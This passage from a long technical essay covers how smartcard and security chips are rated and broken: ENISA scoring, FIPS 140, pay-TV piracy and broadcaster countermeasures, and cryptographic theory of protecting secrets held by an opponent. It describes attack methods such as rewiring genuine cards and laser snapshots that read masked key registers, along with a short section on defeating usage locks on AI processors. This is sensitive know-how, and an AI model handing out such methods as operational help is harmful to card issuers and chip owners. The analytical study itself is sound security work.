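The total of 30 puts the chip at the top of the moderate band, and small changes in judgement would change the total. ENISA allows the 6 points for more than four months only when the laboratory extrapolates from solid measurements, so a strict evaluator might give 5. If the evaluator counted chip editing and reverse engineering as two fields of expertise, the total would rise to 34, which is high. If Tarnovsky had used more than 100 chips, it would be 32, also high.

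ENISA classes equipment mainly by purchase price, but allows evaluators to reconsider the class if the equipment is easy to rent, as a FIB is. Treating the FIB as specialised equipment would cut the total to 26.

Electronic Specifier's *Infineon's TPM Security Chips Receive Global TCG and Common Criteria Certification* reported that Infineon's Trusted Platform Module had passed an evaluation at the "moderate" level. That level is consistent with a score of 30, though the announcement may concern a different chip from the one Tarnovsky opened.

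A master key shared by all the chips would change the result much more than any of these judgements. ENISA gives no points for exploitation if the attack's inventor has already extracted such a key, because the instructions can include it. If a broadcaster had put one key in every card, Tarnovsky's attack on the same chip would score 17, which is 13 points lower and only a basic rating. ENISA also notes that an attack with bespoke equipment should rate at least moderate, so an evaluator would have to reconcile the two rules.

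### Three months, four months, five years

ENISA gives the same points for time to any attack that takes more than four months, whether it takes five months or two years. The only exception is an attack scored "not practical", meaning it would take too long to be useful, which gives the chip a high rating whatever the other scores.

ENISA suggests three to five years as a general threshold for calling an attack "not practical", because operators normally replace a generation of cards in that time and may also change the system-wide keys. But it prefers evaluators to judge each case. If a card holds only its owner's keys and the operator cancels them within days of a reported loss, even a one-week attack is not practical. If the card holds system-wide keys, an attack that takes a year may still succeed. These judgments depend on how soon the operator replaces cards or cancels keys, so the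 threshold gives little assurance about a device whose keys nobody will ever replace.

The laboratory also has little time. ENISA expects testing a new chip from scratch to take about three person-months, and thinks an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking one. The evaluator uses the results to estimate how long a full attack would take. Tarnovsky spent at least six months on the Infineon chip, and Roche's work on EUCLEAK stretched over two years.

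ENISA also treats an attack as not practical if it needs too many sample chips. For a product with 20,000 chips in existence, the limits are about 1,025 chips to invent the attack and 248 to repeat it. These limits never exceed 2,000 and 500, however large the production run.

A chip's score can fall even if the chip doesn't change. When a new type of attack appears, the time its inventor spent developing it counts towards the score until a date that the certification bodies choose. Slides from the evaluation laboratory CESTI LETI describe the state of the art as moving extremely quickly, and define a secure product at what was then the top level as one that resists known attacks. Poll's *Attacking smartcards* says that attackers may now easily break a ten-year-old card.

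ENISA lists machine learning, one of the newer methods, among profiled attacks. In these, the attacker first measures a copy of the chip whose secrets he knows, builds a model of how its current or radiation depends on them, and then applies the model to the target. Getting the copy is often the hard part. A laboratory that uses a special sample from the manufacturer adds up to 9 points to the score, but ENISA also tells evaluators to check for "sibling products", similar chips on sale with fewer protections. Roche bought a programmable card with such a chip to practise for his attack on the YubiKey.

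Software that speeds up reverse engineering would lower the scores only a little. If it had cut Tarnovsky's preparation from six months to three weeks, his total would have dropped from 30 to 27. He would still have needed the FIB, and ENISA rates anyone who can operate an advanced one as an expert, even if the attack is simple.

### Level 4

The United States certifies cryptographic modules under a separate standard, FIPS 140, which uses four levels instead of a points total. Anderson traces the levels to IBM engineers, who proposed six. The government adopted the first three and made the sixth its level 4, leaving a large gap between levels 3 and 4. Experts could often break level 3 devices easily. From the 1990s until 2019, many of the better commercial products aimed for something between the two, which the industry called level 3.5 or 3+.

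The current version, FIPS 140-3, came into force in September 2019 after about a decade of consultation, and refers to two international standards for most of its content. Level 4 is still the highest. Critics had complained that older versions ignored software faults such as buffer overflows and flaws in the commands a module accepts. Attackers used these flaws against high-end modules, including the IBM 4758, whose hardware had passed at level 4.

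### Years without a public break

Many certified chips go for years without a published break, and buyers can reasonably take some comfort in that. After Tarnovsky's talk, the Trusted Computing Group told CBS News that his attack would be "exceedingly difficult to replicate in a real-world environment". Poll thinks the important question is whether an attacker would have to spend more than he could gain. If a bank card has a modest balance and keys unique to that card, breaking it is not worth six hours on an expensive machine to a thief.

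But a lack of published attacks can be misleading. Infineon's signature software looked sound until Roche published his attack, and DigiCipher 2 looked sound until Gerlinsky broke it. In both cases, the lack of attacks reflected how few people had tried and published, as well as the strength of the design. Manufacturers help keep that number small by restricting the supply of smartcard chips. An intelligence agency that could read such a chip would also have good reason to keep that secret.

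The absence of breaks is more informative in pay-TV, because pirates have to sell clone cards to make money and the broadcaster can buy one. If millions of households have had a card for years and no clones appear, pirates probably couldn't produce them at a profit. This evidence is weaker now that sharing and restreaming give pirates cheaper ways to supply the same programmes.

### Usage limits on AI processors

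*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes how some engineers now want to put locks on AI processors, which are much more valuable than smartcards. A government holding these processors would be a class III attacker with unsupervised access and perhaps thousands of specimens. Like the bomb thief in the weapons planners' scenario, it could sacrifice many of them to learn how to unlock the rest. By Anderson and Kuhn's second rule, a lock would need explosives and guards to stop such a holder with near certainty. Under an agreement with inspections, the hardware would have to do less, because a processor would only need to show that somebody had tampered with it.

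The seismometer is an imperfect model for this because it could sit in concrete for years. A processor in a data centre needs cooling, power and repairs, so inspectors would have to examine the chips or a random sample of them. Inspection also works only while the holder cares about being caught. If a government decided to leave the agreement, it could turn the inspectors away, and the lock would then only delay it.

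## Recovering after a break: new cards, countermeasures and key management

A pirate pay-TV card worked only until the broadcaster changed something. Sky posted new cards to its subscribers, then altered the broadcast so that the old ones stopped working. DirecTV, the largest satellite broadcaster in the United States, also sent out software that damaged pirates' cards while they were in the receiver. EchoStar, which ran the rival Dish Network, replaced more than 9 million cards after someone published instructions for breaking them.

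The table compares how long the cards lasted. Kuhn recorded the dates of Sky's switches. Most of the DirecTV dates come from an archived copy of Wikipedia's *DirecTV* and could be a year out.

| Card | In use | How pirates got round it | Time to break | What the broadcaster did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky 07 | Until 18 May 1994 | Clone cards | Unknown; the hash was out by early 1993 | Countermeasures in 1993, then a card swap |
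| Sky 09 | 18 May 1994 to 31 October 1995 | Clone cards | Under 18 months | Countermeasures in 1995, then a card swap |
| Sky 10 | From 31 October 1995 | Reused the custom chip from genuine cards | At least six months | Ended analogue broadcasts on 1 October 2001 |
| DirecTV F | 1994 to 1997 | Clone cards | Soon after launch | Card swap |
| DirecTV H | 1996 to 2002 | Reprogrammed genuine cards | About a year | Countermeasures, including the strike of 21 January 2001, then a card swap |
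| DirecTV HU | From 1999 until the swap that began in 2002 | Glitched and reprogrammed genuine cards | Up to two years | Card swap |
| DirecTV P4 and later | From 2002 | No publicly known break | – | Issued newer cards in 2004 and 2005 |
| EchoStar's early cards | 1990s until a swap between 2003 and 2005 | Reprogrammed cards | Disputed; instructions were online by December 2000 | Replaced over 9 million cards |
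| EchoStar's replacement | From the swap | PC software, then the cards themselves | Within about two years | Moved to a newer system |

### Clone cards

In early 1993 somebody obtained the secret hash functions of several channels that used VideoCrypt, including Sky, the Adult Channel and JSTV. According to Kuhn, most of these channels used the same hash and signature and differed only in a table of 32 secret bytes. Once pirates had the algorithm, they needed only another 32 bytes to add a channel.

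Pirates put the hash into clone cards, small circuit boards with a cheap microcontroller. The program was simpler than the genuine one because it left out activation, cancellation and pay-per-view. A clone answered every message with the correct control word, and the commands that switched off genuine cards had no effect on it.

Either somebody at News Datacom had leaked the hash or somebody had extracted it from a card, and Kuhn called extraction very difficult but theoretically possible. Several channels' tables were compromised at about the same time, which fits either explanation. An insider could have copied all the tables from the company's files, and anyone who had learned to read one card could have bought the others and read them too.

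Sky responded as the system's designers had intended, by replacing the cards. It distributed the 09 series in spring 1994, and when it changed the broadcast hash on 18 May, every clone stopped working. The station's messages contained a counter of months since January 1989, which jumped that day from May to August 1994. Kuhn thought Sky might originally have planned the switch for August. Sky switched again, to the 10 series, on 31 October 1995. Kuhn wrote that after both switches it took a long time for anyone to get the new hash.

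### Tests that only genuine cards could pass

Between card swaps, Sky and News Datacom looked for ways to disable the clones. Clones handled ordinary messages correctly but reacted to some unusual ones differently from genuine cards. Sky broadcast such messages as countermeasures several times in 1993 and 1995, at almost no cost. Pirates easily found and fixed the small bugs each time, but their customers needed updated cards before they could watch again.

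The 09 card had a more elaborate built-in test. According to Kuhn's slides, a special command code made the card treat 16 bytes of the message, which normally held the endings of card numbers, as a list of tiny instructions called nanocommands. The card ran these after checking the signature and before the last 64 rounds of the hash. Each nanocommand made the processor jump to a calculated address in deliberately obscure machine code. Some read or wrote bytes of the card's memory, and many added extra rounds to the hash.

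The extra rounds changed the control word, so a clone that ignored them produced the wrong one. Because there was no yes-or-no check to remove, a pirate had to work out what each nanocommand did on the genuine processor and write code that had the same effect on a different one. His code also had to reproduce any effect that depended on the contents of the genuine card's memory.

Kuhn concluded that obscure programs and customised processors defeated pirates for only a few days. He recommended that designers follow Kerckhoffs' principle, which says that a system should stay secure even if the opponent knows everything about it except the key. A broadcaster can generate a new key at any time, but once pirates understand a piece of obscure code, the designer has to invent another.

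### The custom chip in the 10 card

Sky's 10 card had a custom chip beside the processor, and nobody sold that chip separately. Sky had at least six months with hardly any piracy.

Pirates then found a way to use the custom chip without copying it, because the chip would compute the key for any processor connected to it. Kuhn's slides show that pirates drilled two small holes from the contact side and filled them with conductive silver ink to connect the wires inside the card to contacts it did not use. They also cut a line inside the card. An outside processor could then replace the card's own and get keys from the genuine custom chip.

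Every pirate card of this kind used up a genuine Sky card. A cancelled card would work, because cancellation did not disable the custom chip, but pirates had to collect the cards one at a time. For the 07 series they had needed only blank microcontrollers.

The outside processor in Kuhn's example was the Dallas DS5002FP, the security chip whose memory encryption he later defeated. Pirates presumably chose it to protect their own program from competitors. They also have to secure their cards against the holder, since a rival can buy one and copy it.

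### DirecTV's H card

DirecTV's first cards, the F series, had no custom chip, and pirates soon sold imitations. The H card had one, so pirates instead reprogrammed genuine H cards to open every channel. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*, much of their research took place in Canada, where DirecTV had no licence to operate and selling hacked cards was not a crime.

A viewer's dish can't transmit to the satellite. DirecTV's receivers sent back billing information by telephone, and a viewer could unplug the line. Keough's *DirecTV Gets Aggressive on Signal Theft* quotes company spokesman Robert Mercer as saying that DirecTV could not tell whether somebody was using a hacked card.

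DirecTV could still send instructions to the cards. US Customs agents used this ability in an undercover operation, selling pirate cards through their own website with the cooperation of DirecTV and NDS (formerly News Datacom). According to the Department of Justice's *Undercover Customs Operation Results in Charges and Pleas* (2000), the agents had sold 3,577 cards by June 1999 for more than $516,000, about $144 each. A single card sold for $325 to $425 on the black market. On 2 and 6 July, DirecTV's countermeasures shut down every card the agents had sold, along with most other known pirate versions.

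### The strike of 21 January 2001

Pirates were soon selling hacked H cards again, and they had learned to protect them from such broadcasts. The Register pieced together DirecTV's response from sources among the pirates:

1. During the 1990s, DirecTV broadcast programs that searched cards for pirate code and damaged any card that contained it.
2. Pirates made their hacked cards read-only, so that the receiver could no longer write these programs to them.
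3. DirecTV sent a few bytes of data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. Pirates had to add the bytes by hand or make their cards writable again.
4. DirecTV kept adding bytes until November 2000, for a total of 63 updates. By then pirates had realised that the bytes were pieces of a program. They analysed it and predicted that DirecTV could use it to disable their cards permanently.
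5. On the evening of Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command. The program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once.

Pirates could block commands sent to their cards, but the receiver required certain bytes before it would show a picture. To keep watching, pirates and their customers had to install the program themselves.

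Coding Horror's blog post *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* reproduces a 2001 account of DirecTV's strike against hacked cards. According to that account, pirates usually released a fix within 10 or 15 minutes of an update, and DirecTV began sending several updates a week about four months before the strike. The account also claims that the strike rewrote the first eight bytes of each hacked card to read "GAME OVER", which fits in eight bytes only without the space.

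In the second account, a Wired article, Christopher Tarnovsky claimed to have created the attack. He had worked for NDS before he opened the Infineon chip. Wired described about five dozen parts sent over two months. That agrees with The Register's count of 63 updates, but The Register had them starting more than a year before the strike. DirecTV would not explain publicly how it had carried out the attack.

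Nobody knows how many cards the strike destroyed:

- The Register reported "thousands".
- Wired reported tens of thousands.
- The 2001 account cited estimates of 100,000 cards and 98 per cent of the pirates' ability to steal the signal.
- Keough reported hundreds of thousands.

Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* cites a pirate website's estimate that the strike disabled 75 to 80 per cent of hacked cards. DirecTV called the strike its most successful so far but gave no number. It had no way to detect the cards, so it could not have counted them directly. Keough also quotes a trade editor's estimate that 500,000 people in the United States and Canada were stealing satellite television, counting all companies. Keough's figure of hundreds of thousands of dead H cards would be a large share of that total, so it is possible but looks high.

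Before the strike, pirates had repaired looped cards with an "unlooper", which lowered the card's voltage until the processor escaped the loop. Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* reported that this no longer worked on most of the damaged cards. Some pirates instead put a PC between the receiver and the card. The PC imitated a working card, hid the damaged parts of the real one and shielded it from the satellite's commands. Others used a boot loader, a device that overrode the damage.

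The strike made piracy more expensive. Keough put the price of a hacked card at $150 to $300, and a repair could cost that much again. A legitimate dish, box and card cost as little as $50 plus the subscription. But the Canadian dealer Martin Mullen cleared $4.4 million in six weeks by reprogramming DirecTV cards that a countermeasure had damaged, according to testimony in a Florida court. Mercer himself called the strike "a short-term solution".

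### Replacing 15 million cards

The operator of one pirate website told Next TV that PC emulation would work "until the very last day they use the H card stream". DirecTV had to keep broadcasting messages for the old H cards while honest customers still used them, and pirates could keep watching until those broadcasts stopped.

DirecTV began replacing the cards in April 2002. According to Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again*, the company planned to send more than 15 million cards to over 10 million customers within six months. Each card cost less than $10, but DirecTV also had to pay for postage, printing and customer service. An executive put the total at "several tens of millions of dollars".

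DirecTV tested its instructions on focus groups, set up a channel that demonstrated the card change, and gave customers three weeks to activate a new card, as Widescreen Review's *DIRECTV To Begin Distribution Of New Generation Access Cards* (2002) reported. Once the company turned off the old signal, the H and HU cards would be useless, even if pirates had repaired them. DirecTV hoped some owners of the old cards would then subscribe.

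It also took over the design of its security from NDS. An executive said that the company could then start on a new card sooner, without asking a supplier for changes and negotiating a fee.

### EchoStar v. NDS

The companies that made pay-TV cards could also open their rivals' cards. Oliver Kömmerling, Kuhn's co-author on the 1999 paper about smartcard design, told the Australian Financial Review (*Breaking the pay-TV code-breakers*, 2002) that he had been a consultant to NDS since mid-1996, had helped it set up a research centre in Haifa, Israel, and had recruited and trained the centre's engineers.

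Two NDS employees, David Mordinson and Zvi Shkedy, reverse-engineered a card EchoStar was using and wrote a report on its weaknesses. In December 2000 an unknown person using an alias posted online a method for reverse-engineering EchoStar's cards. EchoStar spent $94.6 million replacing all its cards that used the same encryption, according to *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2008). For 9 million cards, that is about $10.50 each.

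EchoStar sued in 2003, claiming that NDS was behind the posting, and sought nearly $2 billion. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* reported that NDS's engineers admitted in court that they had reverse-engineered satellite cards but denied leaking anything. NDS argued that information on hacking EchoStar had been online since 1996, and that EchoStar had warned investors in the late 1990s that it might have to replace its cards. Next TV dated the replacement to 2003 in one report, but to 2004 and 2005 in *NDS, Dish Urged to Settle Up*.

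In May 2008, after a four-week trial, the jury found that NDS was not responsible for the posting but was liable for a test Tarnovsky ran in November 2000. He had read online that people could reprogram DirecTV cards to receive EchoStar's channels, and tried it in front of his supervisor. The jury put the actual damages at $45.69 on each of two claims and added $1,500 in statutory damages.

Each side claimed victory, and the judge ordered each to pay part of the other's legal fees. The Ninth Circuit's *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010) reversed this and awarded NDS $17,936,237.80 in fees. It held that NDS had won the case in every way that mattered and called the test "an incidental event". In January 2012, the Supreme Court declined to hear EchoStar's appeal. That February, the *Amended Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California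 awarded EchoStar a total of $1,922.01 and kept an order forbidding NDS to intercept EchoStar's signal.

The trial did not establish who published the method, but one anonymous posting was enough to make EchoStar replace every card that shared the same encryption.

### A pool of keys

Kuhn's slides describe a scheme that would let a broadcaster recover from such a break by replacing only a few cards. The broadcaster creates 300 keys and arranges them in 10 rows of 30. Each card receives one randomly chosen key from each row. To send a new work key, the broadcaster encrypts a separate copy of it under each of the 300 keys, or under each of the 30 keys in a single row. A genuine card needs to decrypt only one copy.

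When pirates open some cards and extract their keys, the broadcaster stops using those keys. A subscriber's card still works if at least one of its 10 keys remains secret, so the broadcaster has to replace only the cards whose keys are all known to the pirates.

With L rows of K keys each and C opened cards, the share of cards to replace follows in three steps:

1. The chance that one opened card does not contain a particular key is 1 − 1/K.
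2. The chance that none of the C opened cards contains it is (1 − 1/K)^C, so the pirates have it with probability 1 − (1 − 1/K)^C.
3. A card has L keys, one from each row, so the chance that the pirates have them all is (1 − (1 − 1/K)^C)^L.

For L = 10 and K = 30, and a broadcaster with 9 million cards, this gives:

| Cards opened | Chance that pirates have a given key | Share of cards to replace | Cards to replace |
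|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 0.08% | about 7,500 |
| 50 | 82% | 13% | about 1.2 million |
| 100 | 97% | 71% | about 6.4 million |

The scheme would also suit a slow broadcast channel. At ten messages a second, the broadcaster could send 300 copies of a new key in half a minute. It could therefore change work keys often, which would make blockers useless.

Opening 20 chips at Tarnovsky's pace, with a rented focused ion beam, would cost about $52,000. Opening 100 would cost $260,000 and force the broadcaster to replace 6.4 million cards, which at $10 each would cost $64 million. A rich pirate could therefore still do a lot of damage, but the broadcaster could enlarge the pool of keys without storing more keys on each card. With 300 keys in each row, a pirate who opened 100 cards would force the broadcaster to replace only about 30 cards out of 9 million. The broadcaster would then have to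 send up to 3,000 copies of each new work key, which would take five minutes.

These calculations assume that the broadcaster knows which keys the pirates have. A pirate could open 20 cards, put the keys from one into his clones, and hold the rest back until the broadcaster stopped using the first set. The broadcaster would have to keep buying pirate cards to find out which keys they contained. Kuhn thought that any operator should routinely watch the pirate market. A key pool also doesn't stop viewers from sharing the control words from a genuine card.

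### What recovery required

Broadcasters could recover from a break because they had a live channel to every receiver, and a pirate who blocked that channel also lost the programme. DirecTV used this channel to make its receivers require new data from the cards. Pirates could filter or fake individual messages, but they had to keep responding to whatever the company sent next.

The broadcaster also needed a way to change its customers' keys without giving the new ones to pirates. Sky and DirecTV knew where their subscribers lived and could post new cards to them. Subscription income paid for the cards. If a subscription costs $50 a month, six days' income covers a $10 card. Both companies also needed engineers who could learn how pirates had broken the old card and design a replacement. Kuhn wrote that designers of any large system must plan for such changes from the start.

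Finally, changing the keys worked only if customers needed the new ones. A football match loses most of its value once it is over, so a pirate who can decrypt only last month's broadcasts has little to sell. But changing the keys doesn't protect anything that people have already recorded and can decrypt. It also would not have helped if the card had been guarding a secret that a thief needed to read only once.

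### Whether the later cards held

Replacing the cards ended piracy of the old ones, but pirates sometimes broke the replacements too. In August 2005, shortly before EchoStar turned off its old encryption on the main channels, somebody released software that let a PC with a satellite receiver card decrypt the new system. A few months later, pirates also broke early versions of the new cards.

Premiere, a German broadcaster, also had to replace its cards more than once. According to Digital TV News' *Premiere Chooses NDS VideoGuard® to Secure its Pay-TV Platforms* (2008), it had already moved to a new generation when it chose NDS's VideoGuard system in April 2008, and it warned that changing the encryption was a highly complex procedure.

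DirecTV's cards from 2002 onwards are the best evidence that later cards stayed unbroken. Pirates broke the earlier F, H and HU cards within about two years, but no break of the P4 card or its successors is publicly known. However, DirecTV introduced a newer card in 2004, because the P4 had compatibility problems with some receivers, and another in 2005. A pirate who spent two years breaking the P4 might therefore have found that DirecTV was about to retire it.

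Kuhn predicted in his slides that pirates would reverse-engineer any security chip "within weeks" if they saw a chance to make a million dollars. That was too pessimistic about the cards DirecTV issued after 2002, at least if a card counts as broken only when clones are on sale. *Pay-TV smartcard hacking*, an article in The Conversation, noted that newer pay-TV systems had better security but that attackers' techniques had improved too.

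By then pirates could also use card sharing. In 2016 a German court confirmed the conviction of a man who had sold access to the programmes of Sky Deutschland, formerly Premiere, through a card-sharing server. Digital TV Europe's *Sky secures computer fraud ruling on card-sharing* (2016) described card sharing as one of the most common forms of pay-TV piracy.

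## What theory allows: secrets in an opponent's hands

Card designers and pirates worked by trial and error, and nobody could say in advance how long a card would resist attack. Cryptographers have tried to prove what a designer can and cannot keep secret from somebody who holds the device. Each proof depends on an assumption about the holder, such as how many wires he can watch at once or which mathematical problems he cannot solve.

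### Software alone

A broadcaster would save a lot of money if it could replace the card with a scrambled program that customers could run without finding the key inside. Cryptographers call a tool that scrambles programs this way an obfuscator. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, published by Barak, Goldreich and colleagues in 2001, defines an ideal obfuscator. The scrambled program must compute the same function as the original, and it must reveal nothing beyond what a person could learn from a sealed box that runs the original and shows only its answers.

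Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Somebody who has a program's code can give that code to another program as input, which he can't do with a sealed box. A simplified version of the proof uses two programs that contain the same two long random strings, α and β:

- Program C returns β if its input is α, and zeros otherwise.
- Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β.

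If the holder runs the scrambled D on the scrambled C, he gets 1, because scrambling must not change what either program computes. He now knows that C does not always return zero. With two sealed boxes, he would have to guess α to find that out.

The full proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography already depends on them. From such a function, Barak and colleagues built a family of programs whose source code anyone can reconstruct from any program that does the same job. Someone who could only run the program in a sealed box couldn't work out even one particular bit of the code. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or the scrambled program makes occasional mistakes. They also built encryption and signature schemes that meet the usual standards of security, but whose keys anyone can extract from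 any program that encrypts or signs with them.

Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived. It rules out a general method for hiding programs, but it does not show that a particular program, such as the hash in Sky's cards, is impossible to hide.

### A weaker obfuscator

Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is a weaker guarantee. If two programs are the same size and produce the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which of them an obfuscated version came from.

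iO can still hide a secret. Suppose one program stores a long random password and compares it with whatever the user types. Another stores only f(password), where f is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same output, and compares that with f of what the user types. The two programs always agree, and the second doesn't reveal the password. If someone could extract the password from an obfuscated copy of the first program, they could either extract it from an obfuscated copy of the second, which would mean reversing f, or tell the two copies apart, which iO rules out. The obfuscated first program therefore hides the password too. But iO gives no such guarantee if every program that does the same job reveals the secret, as in Barak and colleagues' family of programs.

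*Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to construct iO if four mathematical problems are hard enough, but a quantum computer could solve one of them. According to *Separating Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Falsifiable Assumptions* (2026), nobody has a version that resists quantum computers and rests on equally well-founded assumptions. Researchers have proposed quantum-resistant candidates. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes one as relying partly on a new, specially devised problem. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) calls the quantum-resistant schemes largely impractical.

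Even a perfect obfuscator would not have prevented piracy of Sky's cards, because a pirate could have copied the whole obfuscated program and sold it without learning the key.

### Splitting each bit into shares

A chip can at least make its wires harder to read than a file. In *Private Circuits* (2003), Ishai, Sahai and Wagner considered an attacker who can read any t wires of a running chip during one clock cycle but can't move the probes within that cycle. They designed circuits in which those t wires reveal nothing about the secret.

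The chip never stores or uses a secret bit directly. It splits the bit into random shares that combine to give the bit. The combining operation is XOR, written ⊕, which gives 1 if an odd number of the shares are 1. To resist two needles (t = 2), the chip needs three shares. It picks two at random and sets the third so that the total comes out right. There are four equally likely ways to share each bit:

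| Secret bit | Possible shares |
|---|---|
| 0 | 000, 011, 101, 110 |
| 1 | 001, 010, 100, 111 |

If the attacker reads the first two shares, he sees 00, 01, 10 or 11 with equal probability, whether the secret is 0 or 1. The same is true of any other two shares. No amount of computing helps him, because the two shares contain no information about the secret.

The chip must also calculate with the shares without ever recombining them. To flip a bit, it flips one share. An AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, is harder. Suppose the inputs are a = 1, with shares 0, 1, 0, and b = 1, with shares 1, 1, 1. The chip needs shares of the output, c.

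1. It picks a random bit for each pair of positions, for example z₁₂ = 1, z₁₃ = 0 and z₂₃ = 1.
2. It calculates a partner for each random bit:
   - z₂₁ = (z₁₂ ⊕ a₁b₂) ⊕ a₂b₁ = (1 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 1 = 0
   - z₃₁ = (z₁₃ ⊕ a₁b₃) ⊕ a₃b₁ = (0 ⊕ 0) ⊕ 0 = 0
   - z₃₂ = (z₂₃ ⊕ a₂b₃) ⊕ a₃b₂ = (1 ⊕ 1) ⊕ 0 = 0
3. It calculates the shares of c:
   - c₁ = a₁b₁ ⊕ z₁₂ ⊕ z₁₃ = 0 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 0 = 1
   - c₂ = a₂b₂ ⊕ z₂₁ ⊕ z₂₃ = 1 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 0
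   - c₃ = a₃b₃ ⊕ z₃₁ ⊕ z₃₂ = 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 0 = 0

The shares 1, 0, 0 combine to give 1, which is correct. Each random bit appears twice in the total and cancels out.

A single needle on the wire carrying a₁b₂ reads a value that depends on shares from two positions, so the basic proof uses 2t + 1 shares to protect against t needles, or five shares for two needles. Ishai and colleagues note that mixing one more random bit into each of these products reduces the number to t + 1.

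The size of the circuit grows with the square of t. Before that extra mixing, the example replaces one AND gate with 21 gates and three random bits. Resisting ten needles would take 11 shares and 341 gates for each AND gate, so a cipher with 10,000 AND gates would need about 3.4 million. Coron and Spignoli's *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model* describes another method whose running time grows only in proportion to t. For the standard cipher AES, it is faster than ordinary sharing only when t is at least 6,000.

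The chip must also choose new shares every time it uses the key. Shares from different runs can't be combined to recover the key, so an attacker can't merge recordings of a repeated transaction the way pay-TV pirates did.

The proof covers an attacker who reads wires but doesn't change them. If he could hold the random number generator at 0, every share but the last would be 0, and the last would be the secret. In *Private Circuits II*, Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues designed circuits to keep a secret from an attacker who can change any number of wires.

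A chip cannot in general be protected against an attacker who reads every wire, because someone who sees everything it does effectively has its program. This follows from a result by Barak and colleagues, and it rules out the general protection that Ishai, Sahai and Wagner would have liked to provide.

### Reading all the shares at once

Limiting the attacker to t wires seemed reasonable, since probing equipment costs more with each needle. Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues reported in *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) that the most advanced needle station then on sale had eight needles. They used a laser instead, which gave them as many probes as they wanted.

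Earlier laser probing detected transistors that were switching. Krachenfels and colleagues stopped the chip's clock and varied the supply voltage periodically, so that every transistor that was on appeared in the image. This revealed the contents of each register. The attack needed only one run, so choosing new shares for the next run made no difference.

Krachenfels and colleagues tested AES circuits with three and five shares on a 60-nanometre FPGA and read every key register without error. The three shares of the first key byte, for example, were A6, 28 and 39 in hexadecimal, which combine to give B7. The scans took 65 minutes for three shares and 108 minutes for five, which would cost $325 and $540 at about $300 an hour for a rented microscope and operator. As shares are added, the number of power recordings an attacker needs grows exponentially, but the laser scan time grows only in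 proportion to the number of shares.

These scans relied on knowing where the key registers were. In another test, on a circuit with two shares, the team took 12 snapshots over 24 hours without knowing which register held what. A program then found the key in under two hours by searching for the arrangement that fitted the cipher. The microscope time would cost about $7,200.

Krachenfels and colleagues named pay-TV cards as a possible target but didn't test one. They tested an FPGA whose clock they controlled from outside. On a chip that generates its own clock, an attacker would have to cut the clock lines with a focused ion beam and drive them with needles. A designer could add a coating that monitors the back of the chip, or heat sensors that keep working when the clock stops.

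The proof is still correct, but a designer who relies on it has to be sure that nobody can read more than t wires at once, and he cannot prove that mathematically.

### How little hardware is enough

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, in *One-Time Programs* (2008), asked how small the trusted part of a device could be. They wanted a program that runs only once, on an input the holder chooses. Software alone can't do this, because the holder can copy it before running it.

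A one-time memory is a simple chip that stores two keys, k₀ and k₁, and a single bit set to 0. When the holder sends it a 0 or a 1, the chip checks that its bit is still 0, changes it to 1, and gives him the matching key. It never accesses the other key.

The rest of the program is an ordinary file containing a garbled circuit, a technique invented by Andrew Yao. The maker chooses two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's table so that one key for each input unlocks exactly one key for the output. Anyone with one key for each bit of the program's input can work through the circuit to the answer, but sees only random keys along the way.

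Each one-time memory holds the keys for one bit of the program's input. Once the holder has taken the key for 0, he can't get the key for 1, so he can't run the program on a different input. The memories also release random bits that unlock the answer only when he has used every memory. The proof needs this because he might choose some of his input after seeing the keys for other bits.

Goldwasser and colleagues let the attacker see all the memory the chip uses. They assume that he can't reset the single bit, that memory the chip never touches doesn't leak, and that one-way functions exist. A smartcard needs much more protection because its processor keeps reusing the same long-lived key.

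However, the garbled circuit is as large as the program's running time, and each use requires a new one. At VideoCrypt's rate of one 256-bit message per 2.5-second control word, one-time programs would use up 368,640 one-time memories per hour of television. *Founding Cryptography on Tamper-Proof Hardware Tokens* (Goyal, Ishai and colleagues, 2010) also describes programs that a holder can run a fixed number of times. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post that shares its title with Goldwasser and colleagues' paper, reports that no product provides the hardware these programs need. The blogger had tried to build them from the security hardware already in phones and cloud services.

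The assumption about untouched memory also looks doubtful, because researchers have read both antifuses and flash memory without running the chip. A holder who could read a one-time memory this way would get both keys and could run the program on any input.

### Keys that nobody can copy

Quantum mechanics could in principle prevent copying without a tamper-proof chip. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be 0, 1 or a combination called a superposition, such as (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Suppose a machine copies 0 to 00 and 1 to 11. It must act on each part of a superposition separately, so it would turn this one into (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Two real copies would be (|00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩)/2, which is a different state. So no machine can copy every unknown state. Measuring an unknown state generally changes it.

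*Unclonable Decryption Keys* (Georgiou and Zhandry, 2020) proposed using such states as decryption keys. Its security proof relied on an idealised model, which *Hidden Cosets and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (Coladangelo, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoided.

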